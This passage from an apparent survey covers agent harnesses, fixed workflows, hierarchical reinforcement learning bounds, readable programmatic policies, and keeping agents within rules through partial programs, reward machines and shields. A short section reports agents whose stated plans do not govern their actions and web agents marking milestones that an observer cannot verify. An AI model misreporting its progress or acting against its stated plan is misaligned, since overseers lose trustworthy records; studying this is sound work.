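|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Remembering its earlier reasoning made Astra more successful and cheaper to run, presumably because it had less to work out again. OpenAI reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Comparisons between models can be badly misleading if they ignore the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard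 harness.

The result is weak evidence about task decomposition, because neither harness told Astra how to divide up a game. A designer could hardly have written a workflow for games whose rules the player has to discover. Astra did produce some structure of its own. Its notes contained short plans that listed moves in order, in a notation it had invented. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then separate programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols.

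### Where fixed steps still pay

Fixed workflows best suit tasks whose steps are known in advance and rarely change, such as sorting bank questions or translating a program file by file. They are less suited to repairing an unfamiliar repository, because what the model finds in one file determines where it should look next.

Hand-written workflows also make more sense with a weaker model. Agentless did well when models often got lost in long tasks, and the DSPy experiments used models small enough to run cheaply. With strong models, a minimal loop now does about as well as more elaborate harnesses on coding tasks. That is only indirect evidence against workflows, since none of the 2026 harness comparisons above includes a pipeline like Agentless, but it fits Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods eventually overtake built-in knowledge. EnCompass's lead author, Zhening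 Li, wrote in April 2026 that he instead expects the next leap in AI capabilities to come from combining models' existing abilities better.

The cost of a workflow is easier to predict than that of an agent. An agent that keeps its whole conversation rereads it at every turn. If each of 40 turns adds 500 tokens, the model processes $500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 40)$, or 410,000 tokens in total, though providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. Failed runs tend to cost more. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much output as the typical successful one. If a workflow has no open-ended loops, the developer can work out the maximum number of calls beforehand. It can still be expensive, as the $39 translations show.

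A workflow also repeats the same steps every time, but its answers can still vary. Liu and Han's reruns show how unreliable a single agent run can be on hard tasks, but they didn't rerun a workflow for comparison. A developer who needs repeatable results therefore has to test the workflow several times too.

The order itself is sometimes the reason to write the steps down. In the privacy program that Ziems and colleagues tuned, the code always calls the module that removes private details before it contacts the external model. An agent with the same two tools might contact the external model first. The fixed order doesn't guarantee that the module catches every name, but it does guarantee that the module runs. (Runtime rules can impose a similar condition on an agent.)

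Developers can combine designs within a task. A program could let an agent decide how to repair the code, then always run the tests and ask a person to approve the change. For the bridge, the developer could let an agent decide how to gather the materials and have ordinary code check the inventory before the agent uses the factory. If the agent found trees blocking the iron, it could make an axe, and the check would still work.

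## How much experience does task structure save?

Unlike a language model, an agent that starts with an untrained network or an empty table has to learn by trial and error. Written structure can shorten this learning in four ways. It can help the agent find a reward at all, reduce the number of decisions it has to make, let it use what it learns from one subtask in other tasks, and let it ignore facts that don't matter to the current subtask.

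### Finding the first reward

Suppose an agent must reach four subgoals in order, and it has a 5% chance of reaching each one by accident once it has reached the one before. If the agent gets a reward only at the end, the chance that an attempt earns it is $0.05^4$, or 1 in 160,000.

Now suppose the agent gets a signal at every subgoal and can repeat what it has already found. It needs 20 attempts on average to find the first subgoal. It then goes straight there and needs another 20 to find the second, and so on, for an average total of 80.

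The figure of 80 depends on several assumptions. The table shows what happens when one of them fails:

| Situation | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Every subgoal signalled, and repeated perfectly once found | 80 |
| The agent repeats each known subgoal 90% of the time | 94 |
| The agent repeats each known subgoal 50% of the time | 300 |
| One signal is missing | 440 |
| The agent must find each subgoal ten times before it can repeat it | 800 |
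| No signals before the final reward | 160,000 |

With one signal missing, the agent has to find two subgoals by chance in the same attempt, which takes 400 attempts on average. The other two subgoals still take 20 each. Even so, most of the saving remains in every row except the last. The calculation fails if the agent can reach a subgoal in a way that blocks the next one, for example by using up the only wood.

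The figure of 160,000 applies to an agent with no other source of feedback. A novelty reward, like Agent57's, can provide feedback that no designer wrote. Practice on shorter tasks can also help, as it did with policy sketches.

*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for a family of artificial tasks. It measures regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Without the hierarchy, regret grows at least in proportion to $2^{W/2}$, where $W$ is the number of consecutive steps that a single routine could cover. With a perfect hierarchy, the agent only has to plan at the start and end of those steps.

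### Fewer decisions

Options also save practice when rewards are easy to find, because the agent makes fewer decisions. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, analysed a learner whose options are fixed in advance. They split its regret into two parts:

$$\text{regret} = \text{regret from learning to choose options} + T\,(\rho^* - \rho^*_O)$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps, $\rho^*$ is the best possible average reward per step, and $\rho^*_O$ is the best average that the options allow. If the options don't exclude the best policy, the second part is zero.

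For the first part, they prove an upper bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds with and without options are:

$$\big(D_O \sqrt{S} + T_{\max}\big)\sqrt{S\,O\,n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D\,S\,\sqrt{A\,T}$$

$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $O$ the number of options, and $T_{\max}$ the longest time an option can last. $D$ is the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between, and $D_O$ is the same quantity when the agent can use only options. The important change is that $n$, the number of decisions, replaces $T$, the number of time steps.

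Suppose there are as many options as actions, the diameter stays the same, and $T_{\max}$ is small enough to ignore. If options last nine steps on average, $n$ is a ninth of $T$ and the regret bound falls to a third of its value without options. Average regret per step shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so the agent would reach a given average regret in about a ninth of the steps.

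These are worst-case bounds, so they are better at showing which quantities matter than at predicting the saving for a particular agent. The bound above also requires a limit on how long each option can last. For options that can revisit a state and so have no such limit, Fruit and Lazaric's bound eventually becomes worse than the bound without options. Fruit and Lazaric don't know whether this is a weakness of options or of their proof.

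### Learning a repeated part once

A building with 100 identical rooms has many states, but an agent that knows the rooms are identical only has to learn how to move around one of them. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) proves a regret bound for a learner that exploits such repeated sub-problems. The bound depends on the number of states in a sub-problem instead of the number in the whole task, so if each room has nine squares, it depends on nine states instead of 900.

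Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, studied the harder case where the agent learns how to cross a room and which exit to take at the same time. They bound the number of episodes the agent needs before it can stop and guarantee, with high probability, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one the hierarchy allows. When the only reward is for reaching the goal, the bounds without and with the hierarchy are roughly:

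$$\frac{R\,S\,A\,L^2 H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S\,A\,L^2 H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $R$ is the number of rooms, $S$ the number of states within a room, $H$ the number of steps the agent spends on each sub-problem, and $L$ the number of sub-problems in an episode. The hierarchy removes the factor $R$. For more general rewards, the hierarchical bound is lower only if $R$ exceeds $H^2$. With ten steps per sub-problem, the building would need more than 100 rooms.

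In the experiment, each room had nine squares and each building had from 4 to 324 rooms. The number of episodes the hierarchical learner needed before stopping grew with the square root of the number of rooms, because larger buildings need longer routes. The learner without a hierarchy became too slow to test at 121 rooms. In the smallest buildings, the hierarchical learner found a good enough policy sooner than the other learner but took longer to confirm that it was good enough.

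The saving depends on sub-problems actually repeating. Jonsson and colleagues compare their result with an earlier bound by Drappo and colleagues (2025), which allows every sub-problem to have a different layout. That earlier bound grows with the number of sub-problems.

Knowing the reward machine allows another kind of reuse. The rules of walking are the same in every machine state, which is why the replay method works, but an ordinary learner must relearn them for each state. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, designed algorithms that learn these rules once and look up the machine's next state.

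If the machine has $Q$ states, earlier regret bounds grow with $\sqrt{Q}$, but the new bounds don't grow with $Q$ directly. They also replace the diameter with a smaller quantity that accounts for the machine's limited transitions. Together, these changes improve the bound by a factor between $Q^{1/2}$ and $Q^{3/2}$. If the bridge machine returns to "start" after every bridge, it has four states, so the factor is between 2 and 8.

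That result assumes the agent knows the machine. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) extended it to machines whose transitions are probabilistic and initially unknown, such as a door that may need several swipes of a card. The agent then has to learn both the world and the machine, but it can learn them separately. The regret bound depends on the sum of two terms, one for each, instead of their product.

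### Ignoring irrelevant facts

MAXQ showed that a learner can need less practice if each subtask leaves out facts that don't matter to it. *RePReL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) used a planner to supply this state abstraction. The planner, an earlier version of SHOP2, breaks a job such as "transport two passengers" into pickups and drop-offs. A separate policy for each kind of operation then learns the movements.

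The designer also writes down which facts influence which others. For example, only the taxi's location and the passenger's location affect whether the passenger gets in during a pickup. A program works backwards from the reward through these statements and removes every fact that can't affect the current operation.

With three passengers on a five-by-five grid, the full description covers the taxi's square and every passenger's location and destination, and has about 180,000 possible values. A pickup requires only the taxi's square and one passenger's location, which together have 125 possible values. The learner also replaces the passenger's name with a generic one, so practice with one passenger applies to all of them.

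Kokel and colleagues compared RePReL with an options learner and with Illanes and colleagues' method, which also follows a planner's instructions but gives each policy the full description. They averaged the results over five runs. In an office world, RePReL learned to deliver mail optimally in under 10,000 steps, while neither alternative had done so after 30,000. In the taxi world, an agent that had learned to transport one passenger could transport two or three without further practice.

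In the office and the crafting world, RePReL had only two policies, while the alternatives had one for every location (seven and eight respectively), so each RePReL policy got more practice. Each also had a shorter description to work with. The comparison can't fully separate how much each advantage contributed to the results, but it shows that a planner's list of subgoals leaves a lot of possible savings unused.

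Practice on earlier tasks helped least in the office task of visiting four locations, which had little in common with them. The method also depends on the designer's statements being accurate. If the designer forgets to state that a locked gate affects the route, the policy can't distinguish an open gate from a closed one, no matter how much training it receives.

### Could better exploration replace the hierarchy?

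In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested which benefits of learned hierarchies are real, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. HIRO, which sets a new target position every ten steps, did well, while ordinary learners made almost no progress.

First, they trained an ordinary learner on data that came about 30% from HIRO and the rest from its own attempts. If the hierarchy made learning itself easier, this learner should still have done worse than HIRO. Instead, it performed about as well on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that its updates added up rewards over several steps instead of one.

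They then replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways of exploring:

- One method trains a policy to earn rewards and another to reach random positions. It switches between them at intervals, using the reward-seeking policy 80% of the time.
- The other trains five policies to earn rewards and picks one at random for each stretch of steps.

Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the hierarchy's benefit came from better exploration, which an agent could get without a hierarchy. Using separate networks for separate policies also helped, with or without a hierarchy.

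This conclusion also applies to written structure when the hard part of the task is finding the reward. A designer who only wants the agent to explore more widely should try a simpler method first. But going to random positions is much less useful for the bridge task, where the agent has to pick up wood and iron and take them to the factory. A written list of these events identifies the discoveries that matter. Even the random-position method used some human knowledge, because the researchers chose positions as the goals instead of, say, joint angles.

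The experiments also leave out two of the savings described above, the ones that gave RePReL its advantage. Nachum and colleagues trained on one task at a time, without testing transfer, and gave neither policy in their hierarchy a designer's list of irrelevant facts.

Other evidence is mixed. According to Nachum and colleagues, a 2008 study by Jong, Hester and Stone also found that options mainly helped exploration, but only if someone designed them using extensive knowledge of the task. Most of the other gains disappeared when an ordinary learner could reuse stored experience. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by contrast, reports that a hierarchy still helped without its benefits for exploration, generalisation and transfer, because it passed rewards back to earlier decisions more effectively.

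### When the structure slows learning down

Few experiments vary only the quality of the structure. Fruit and Lazaric did this by changing the length of their options. Their agent had to reach a target on a square grid, after which it restarted at a random position. It had four options, one for each direction, and each moved the agent up to $m$ steps but could stop after any step.

As $m$ increased, regret first fell, then rose, and eventually exceeded the regret without options. The best policy was available at every length, but long options made learning harder because an agent that usually moves several squares at a time has trouble stopping at a particular one. On a 20-by-20 grid, the longest direct trip takes 38 steps. Options of up to 4 steps can increase the diameter by as many as 20 steps, and options of up to 10 steps can increase it by as many as 110. Longer options worked best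 on larger grids.

They also analysed options that always move exactly $m$ steps. With these options, the agent may be able to reach the next square only by going to the target and hoping for a lucky restart. The diameter grows by a factor of $1 + m^2$, and no choice of $m$ meets their condition for an improvement.

Subtasks can also have badly chosen endings. Jonsson and colleagues' guarantee requires that a policy that nearly solves a subtask leave the agent in nearly the same situation as one that solves it fully. Suppose "get wood" gives a reward of 1 for the tree on the left and 0.99 for the tree on the right. A learner that goes right has almost solved the subtask, but it ends up in a different place, so the upper level has to plan a different route. While the lower level's policy keeps switching between the trees, the upper level's experience keeps going out of date. In all the examples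 that Jonsson and colleagues know to meet their conditions, each subtask ends in a single state.

Task structure can also lower the best performance an agent can reach. In the earlier example on a line, a rule to get the iron first lengthens the walk from 12 steps to 28. If the agent restarts at 0 after every bridge, it can build at most 357 bridges in 10,000 steps under this rule, compared with 833 in the better order.

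Such a rule may still look good in a short experiment. With the rule, the agent loses $1/12 - 1/28 = 1/21$ of a bridge per step for as long as it runs. Suppose an agent also loses $30\sqrt{T}$ bridges to learning over $T$ steps without the structure, and $10\sqrt{T}$ with it. The structured learner is ahead for the first 176,400 steps and behind afterward. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* also gives examples of tasks that seem compatible with a hierarchy but force a learner to lose an amount of reward proportional to the length of the task.

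### The designer's time

Papers on sample efficiency usually count the agent's steps but not the designer's hours. Kokel and colleagues list everything they wrote about influences between facts, including seven statements for the crafting world, but they don't report how long it took to write and test them. They also had to write the planner's methods and operators. The 2002 planning competition is a rare case with even a rough figure for the designers' time.

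Whether writing the structure saves time overall depends on how long each step takes. Parr and Russell's maze program saved 8,730,000 iterations. A simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second would run these in about 15 minutes, which is probably less time than it takes to write the program, while a robot that takes one step a second would need 101 days. The designer can also save effort by reusing the structure across tasks, as Kokel and colleagues did with the same seven statements for all four of their crafting tasks.

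## Is an agent with written structure easier to understand?

A partial program is easy to read except at its choice points. A reader can see that the agent in the bridge program goes to the factory only after it has both materials, but which tree it visits depends on a table of learned numbers or a neural network. A programmatic policy is written entirely as a short program in a restricted language. The learner outputs this program, so a person can read the whole policy.

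### The bridge as a complete program

Here is the bridge task in this form, with one gap for the learner to fill:

```
def policy():
    if have("wood") and have("iron"):   target = factory
    elif have("wood"):                  target = nearest("iron")
    elif have("iron"):                  target = nearest("wood")
    elif ____ :                         target = nearest("wood")
    else:                               target = nearest("iron")
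    if facing(target):                  return "use"
    return step_towards(target)
```

If the learner fills the gap with `distance("wood") < distance("iron")`, a reader can predict the agent's behaviour without running the program. On the earlier line, where the wood is closer than the iron, the agent gets the wood first and takes the shorter route.

A reader can also find mistakes in written structure. In the earlier example with a tree on each side of the agent, `nearest` sends the agent to the tree in the direction away from the factory, and a person could fix this by changing one line. An agent with a table of Q-values might walk the same way, but nobody could find the cause in a single line.

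### Learning to drive from a neural network

Programs are hard to learn by trial and error because a small edit can change the reward abruptly and most random programs are useless. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) therefore used a neural policy as a teacher in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They tested their method in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the policy reads 29 sensors and controls acceleration and steering.

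The designer first limits the search with what they call a sketch. This is a grammar of permitted programs, not a list of subtask names like the sketches of Andreas and colleagues. For the car, it permits if-then-else tests on the sensors that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering tool for keeping a measurement $x$ near a target:

$$\text{output} = c_1 (\text{target} - x_t) + c_2 \sum_{i=t-4}^{t} (\text{target} - x_i) + c_3 (x_{t-1} - x_t)$$

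The three terms respond to the present error, the sum of the last five errors, and the latest change. The search has to find the tests and the numbers, as follows:

1. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural driver, which drives a lap while the system records its actions.
2. The system generates programs that imitate these actions and keeps the one that earns the most reward.
3. This program drives a lap. For every situation it meets, the system looks up what the neural driver would have done.
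4. The system tries programs with a similar structure, starting with shorter ones, and tunes their numbers. It keeps the program whose actions are closest to the neural driver's across all the recorded situations.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 is necessary because a program may steer towards a wall that the neural driver never approached, and the recordings from the neural driver's own lap contain no guidance for that situation. When either this step or the sketch was left out, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap.

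One of the resulting programs controls the acceleration. In simpler notation, it is:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                target = 0.40
acceleration =  3.97 * (target - rpm_now)
             +  0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
             + 48.79 * (rpm_before - rpm_now)
```

It uses only two of the 29 sensors, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. It aims for a higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the centre. If the engine speed has been 0.42 for the last five readings, the output is about 0.08 in the centre and -0.08 elsewhere, as a reader would expect.

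Suppose the engine speed rises from 0.42 to 0.43 between two readings. The last term contributes -0.49, so the output is about -0.45 even in the centre, where the engine speed is still below its target. A reader who looked only at the two targets would get this case wrong, so predicting the output takes arithmetic even though the program is short.

Verma and colleagues compared their programs with the neural driver on two training tracks, and then tried each on two unfamiliar tracks of similar difficulty:

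| Measure | Neural driver | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | 54.27 seconds | 61.56 seconds |
| Lap time, Aalborg | 109.66 seconds | 158.87 seconds |
| Variation in steering, CG-Speedway-1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Variation in steering, Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The programs were 13% and 45% slower than the neural driver but steered much more smoothly. The neural driver crashed on every unfamiliar track. The programs also handled faulty sensors better. When the two sensors the programs depend on failed half the time, the CG-Speedway-1 program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the neural driver drove 21.

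On CG-Speedway-1, a version with no if-statements was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap. A branch that stands out in the code may therefore have little effect on the driving.

### Improving the program and the network together

A program can't always reproduce what its neural teacher does, and a teacher that crashes is a poor model. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems with a method called PROPEL. It starts with a program $\pi$ and adds a small correction from a neural network $f$:

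$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

Ordinary gradient methods train the network while the program stays fixed. In a step called projection, the system then searches for a new program that imitates the combination $h$. It discards the network and repeats the cycle with the new program. Because $\lambda$ is small, each new program has to imitate only a modestly changed version of the previous one.

In the experiments, PROPEL started from a simple hand-written controller that was slow but never crashed. On the Aalborg track, this controller's median lap time over 25 runs was 244 seconds. PROPEL reduced the median to 147 seconds, compared with 163 for the 2018 method and 101 for the neural driver. The neural driver crashed in 40% of its runs there, and PROPEL's programs crashed in 12%. On Alpine-2, the longest track, the neural driver crashed in 92% of its runs and PROPEL's programs in 16%.

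This reliability is partly due to the hand-written controller. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained neural drivers instead, the resulting programs failed on several tracks.

### Searching a map of programs

The driving programs contain no loops, and a designer has to specify their general shape. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes both limits with a system called LEAPS, whose programs can contain loops and nested conditions. Its test world is Karel, a grid where an agent walks around walls and picks up or puts down markers.

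LEAPS first generates 50,000 random programs and uses most of them to train two networks. An encoder turns a program into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into a program. The training also gives programs with similar behaviour similar numbers. For example, "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" should have nearly the same numbers.

To solve a task, LEAPS samples positions on the map, decodes them into programs and runs the programs. It then samples again near the positions whose programs earned the most reward. The final program runs without the networks that helped find it, and there is no neural policy for it to imitate.

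LEAPS had or tied for the best average score on five of six tasks. On the sixth, which involves collecting a marker from every square, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.90 for a neural policy. A program for this task has to be longer and more complex than most of the random programs LEAPS trained on, so the search was less likely to find one.

### Learning programs without a neural teacher

*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) returned to gradient methods but dropped the neural teacher. Gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly, but a program either has a branch or doesn't. An earlier method, π-PRL, solved this by training a weighted mixture of many program structures, then keeping only the most likely one and retraining it.

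That final cut can remove something the policy needs. On DoorKey, a grid task with a locked door, π-PRL's mixture scored 0.63, but the program extracted from it scored 0.32. Retraining raised the score to 0.66.

DiPRL makes the mixture settle on one structure during training. It adds a penalty for uncertainty about the structure, measured by the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the weight of the structure with depth $d$. If two structures have equal weight, the entropy is 0.69, and choosing one discards half the mixture. If their weights are 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.06, and choosing the larger one discards only 1%. DiPRL adjusts the strength of the penalty as it learns, because too strong a penalty early on can make it settle on a poor program.

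DiPRL scored 0.95 on DoorKey, close to the 0.97 of a standard neural policy. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, π-PRL's reward fell from 363 to -506 at the cut and recovered only to -224, while DiPRL reached 220. These figures are averages over only three runs. DiPRL's programs cannot contain loops, so it can still settle on a readable but inferior program when a task needs repetition.

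In *Scheduling That Speaks*, the same researchers (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) built ProRL, a system that writes programs for factory scheduling. Each program chooses among five well-known rules for deciding which job to do next. ProRL makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each variant by testing them, and keeps the best result.

On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were on average 1.02% longer than the best known ones. Schedules from a neural network choosing among the same five rules were 7.06% longer, and those from a standard solver given an hour per problem were 3.90% longer. On the smallest problems in the same set, ProRL's schedules were 9.14% longer than the best known ones, and the solver's were only 0.02% longer.

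However, ProRL trained separately on each problem, with up to 10,000 attempts, so the results show that it can find good schedules for known problems, but not that one program works well on new problems.

One of ProRL's programs begins with this test:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*machine_load_balance   - 0.84*free_machines
        + 1.20*available_operations   - 0.84*job_time_balance
        - 1.84*operation_time_balance > 0:
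    choose the job with the most work remaining
```

A factory manager would recognise the rule and could see that more free machines make it less likely to apply, but would find it harder to predict the next decision. If all five measurements are 0.5, the sum is 0.24 and the rule applies. If the last measurement rises to 0.7, the sum is -0.13 and it doesn't apply.

### Do people understand these programs?

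Researchers have usually printed an example as evidence that their programs are readable. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that interpretability is hard to demonstrate with experiments, and offered the acceleration program as an example of an interpretable one. In 2026, Hu and colleagues left human evaluation of DiPRL to future work. They also warned that people may trust a program too much because its code is readable, even if nobody has tested its behaviour.

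Trivedi and colleagues tested whether people with a basic understanding of programming could improve LEAPS programs by hand. They gave participants programs that performed poorly on three tasks and asked them to edit the programs. Three edits raised the reward by an average of 97.1%, and five edits raised it by 125%.

This is good evidence that people can read and repair a short program, which nobody can do with the weights of a network. But the acknowledgements thank only three people for taking part. Large percentage gains are also easier when the starting score is low, since a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 is a 125% improvement. A person can sometimes improve a program by trying changes without fully understanding it, and the experiment didn't ask participants to predict what an agent would do.

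### Using a language model as the reader

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses GPT-4 in place of human readers. One copy of the model explains a program in everyday language, without programming terms or a line-by-line account. Another copy is given only this explanation and the rules of the programming language, and tries to reconstruct the program. The score measures how closely the reconstructed program's behaviour matches the original's in the best of five attempts.

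They tested the score on programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. To make the programs harder to read, they added lines that don't affect the behaviour. The table shows how often the rewritten program chose the same action as the original:

| Programs | Original code | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search algorithm | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
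| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The score fell as clutter increased, as a measure of readability should. The percentages look high partly because much of the game consists of workers collecting resources. A different program chosen at random from the first group matched 73.3% of the original's actions, so with the most clutter, GPT-4's explanation was no more useful than a random choice from that group.

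A rewritten program can match the original in tests even if it reflects a misunderstanding of it. In one example, the original gave the highest priority to training workers, but the rewritten version omitted the code that enforced this. The two behaved identically in the test matches because the player couldn't yet use its resources for anything else when it trained workers. They might behave differently if the player started with more resources.

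Bashir and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than the people who need to read the programs, and they regard user studies as the gold standard. They didn't score any neural policies, so their results only compare clear programs with cluttered ones.

### Counting what a reader would have to do

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured policies directly to estimate how hard they are to understand. They used the time a computer needs to compute an action to estimate how hard it is for a reader to work out the action for a single situation. They used the policy's size in bytes to estimate how hard it is to read the whole policy. For a decision tree, the first task can be much easier than the second, because the reader follows only one path through the tree to find an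 action.

Researchers trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural experts. The policies were decision trees, linear equations, small neural networks, and oblique trees, whose tests compare weighted sums with a threshold. They translated every policy into simple Python code with each operation written out in sequence. Without this step, large and small policies of the same type had almost the same measurements.

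No type of policy offered the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task, and simpler policies sometimes performed better. The small policies almost always matched their experts on basic control tasks but usually performed worse than them on simulated robots and Atari games, even though the Atari policies received a list of objects instead of pixels.

Kohler and colleagues report that their measurements agree with earlier user studies, which found decision trees easier to understand than equations or neural networks. The programs above may be less readable than their if-statements suggest, because they also contain arithmetic. ProRL and DiPRL both use weighted sums as their tests, which makes their programs oblique trees, and the car's acceleration comes from a formula.

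Time and size are imperfect measures of how easy a program is to understand. Renaming `have("wood")` to `x7` would make the bridge program smaller and no slower, but much harder for a person to follow.

### Do programs work better in new situations?

Supporters of programmatic policies also argue that short programs generalise better than neural networks. Results on the four unfamiliar tracks in the 2018 driving test support this, and so do the PROPEL results. Verma and colleagues tested policies trained on each of five tracks on the other four, giving 20 combinations. PROPEL's programs usually finished the unfamiliar track in 10 combinations, and the neural drivers usually did so in two.

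The comparison looks less one-sided given how the drivers did on the tracks they were trained on. On two of the five, the neural driver crashed in most runs, so it had little skill to carry over to other tracks. In the 12 combinations of training on one of the other three tracks and testing on a different one, the programs usually finished in five and the neural drivers in two. The neural drivers were faster in both of those two.

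Trivedi and colleagues moved their LEAPS programs from small grids to grids of 100 by 100 squares on two tasks, and the programs kept perfect scores. A neural policy that received the same simple observations scored 0.00 on the large grid for climbing stairs and 0.04 on the large maze. The maze is the better test because the neural policy had scored 1.00 on the small maze, whereas it had scored only 0.13 on the small stairs grid and so had hardly learned that task.

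*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Lelis, 2025) re-examined experiments from four papers and found that neural policies could generalise as well as programs after simple changes to their training. Some needed a simpler network and the same few observations the program used, while others needed a reward that encouraged safer behaviour, such as driving slowly.

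These explanations fit the 2018 driving test well. The program used two sensors for acceleration, while the network received all 29 and could learn to depend on details of one track. The program also drove more slowly, which probably made unfamiliar bends easier. A designer could give a network fewer sensors and a lower speed without making it readable.

Lelis leaves open the possibility that programs have an advantage, arguing that the usual tests don't require what programs are good at. He proposes tasks that need constructs such as a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first out. An agent that has to retrace its route out of a maze could store each turn on a stack and then undo the turns in reverse order. Given enough memory, the same short program would work for a route of any length, while a network trained on short routes might fail on long ones.

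### Readable plans over opaque networks

Most of the agents in the earlier sections are only partly readable. When a reward machine for the bridge is in the state "iron only", an observer knows that the agent has collected iron, if the detector is right. But if the agent then walks left, the state doesn't show whether the agent is heading for a tree, exploring, or following a bad estimate.

The name in a policy sketch is even less informative. It shows which network is in control, but the "get iron" network may also have learned to pick up wood. The written part of a partial program is more dependable because the code enforces it.

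A language model can write out its plan in words, which is easy to read, but the plan may not control the behaviour. The robot tests from 2026 gave mixed results on this. The bottle-opening robot stopped after each named movement, so the name clearly affected what it did, but the cube-sorting models often did not follow a new instruction.

Someone watching those cube-sorting models do the tasks they had practised could have wrongly concluded that they were following the instructions, because the instruction always matched the scene. The problem appeared only when the researchers changed the instruction and kept the scene the same.

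Even when the stated subtask affects the agent's behaviour, it may explain only part of that behaviour. When the household robot model π0.5 generates the subtask "pick up the plate", an observer knows what the robot is doing, but not why it grips the plate on the left.

A list of milestones can also be a poor guide to how an agent succeeds, since the web agents skipped some milestones in many of their successful attempts. If the model marks its own milestones as complete, the record shows only which ones it marked, and someone has to check the website to find out what happened.

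Models don't always write their plans for people, either. Anyone reading GPT-6 Astra's game notes would first have to work out its invented notation.

A designer can test whether an agent follows its stated plan by changing the plan, as the cube-sorting researchers did. Suppose the bridge agent stands between a tree and a patch of grass, and its plan is "get wood". The designer replaces this with "get grass" and changes nothing else. If the agent still walks to the tree, the written plan is not determining its steps.

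## Does written structure keep an agent's behaviour within bounds?

How reliably an agent obeys a rule depends on where the designer puts the rule. An office robot that has to "deliver the coffee without breaking a decoration" may still break one, even though the rule is readable.

In a partial program, the designer can leave the forbidden move out of the choices:

```
act(choose(moves_that_avoid(decorations)))
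```

The learner then can't choose to step on a decoration, even on its first attempt.

A reward machine leaves the move available and withholds the reward if a decoration breaks. The agent has to break some decorations to learn this, and it breaks more as it continues to explore. Suppose its best route passes four squares that are each next to a decoration, and it takes a random step in one of four directions 10% of the time. Its chance of breaking a decoration on each delivery is $1 - 0.975^4$, or about 10%.

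The agent may still break things after it stops exploring. Suppose one route takes 10 steps but has a 30% chance of knocking over a vase, while another takes 14 steps and is safe. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky route has an expected return of $0.7 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.27, and the safe one has a return of $0.9^{13}$, or about 0.25, so the best policy takes the risky route. The designer could change this by adding a large enough penalty for breakages.

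Advice such as "don't step on decorations" discourages a learner from the start from stepping on them, but the learner can overrule it. If the reward depends only on the coffee and walking over a decoration shortens the trip from 8 steps to 6, overruling the advice raises the return from 0.48 to 0.59.

The partial program gives the strongest protection, but only if every move ends where the programmer expects. On a sloping floor, the robot could choose a permitted move and still roll into a vase.

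### Shields

A shield prevents this by looking further ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one from a written rule and a rough model of the environment. Take a robot on this small grid, carrying coffee from B1 to a desk at A4:

```
A1   A2    A3    A4 (desk)
B1   B2 >  B3 >  B4 (vase)
```

The floor slopes at B2 and B3. Whatever the robot tries to do there, it may roll one square to the right. The method works as follows:

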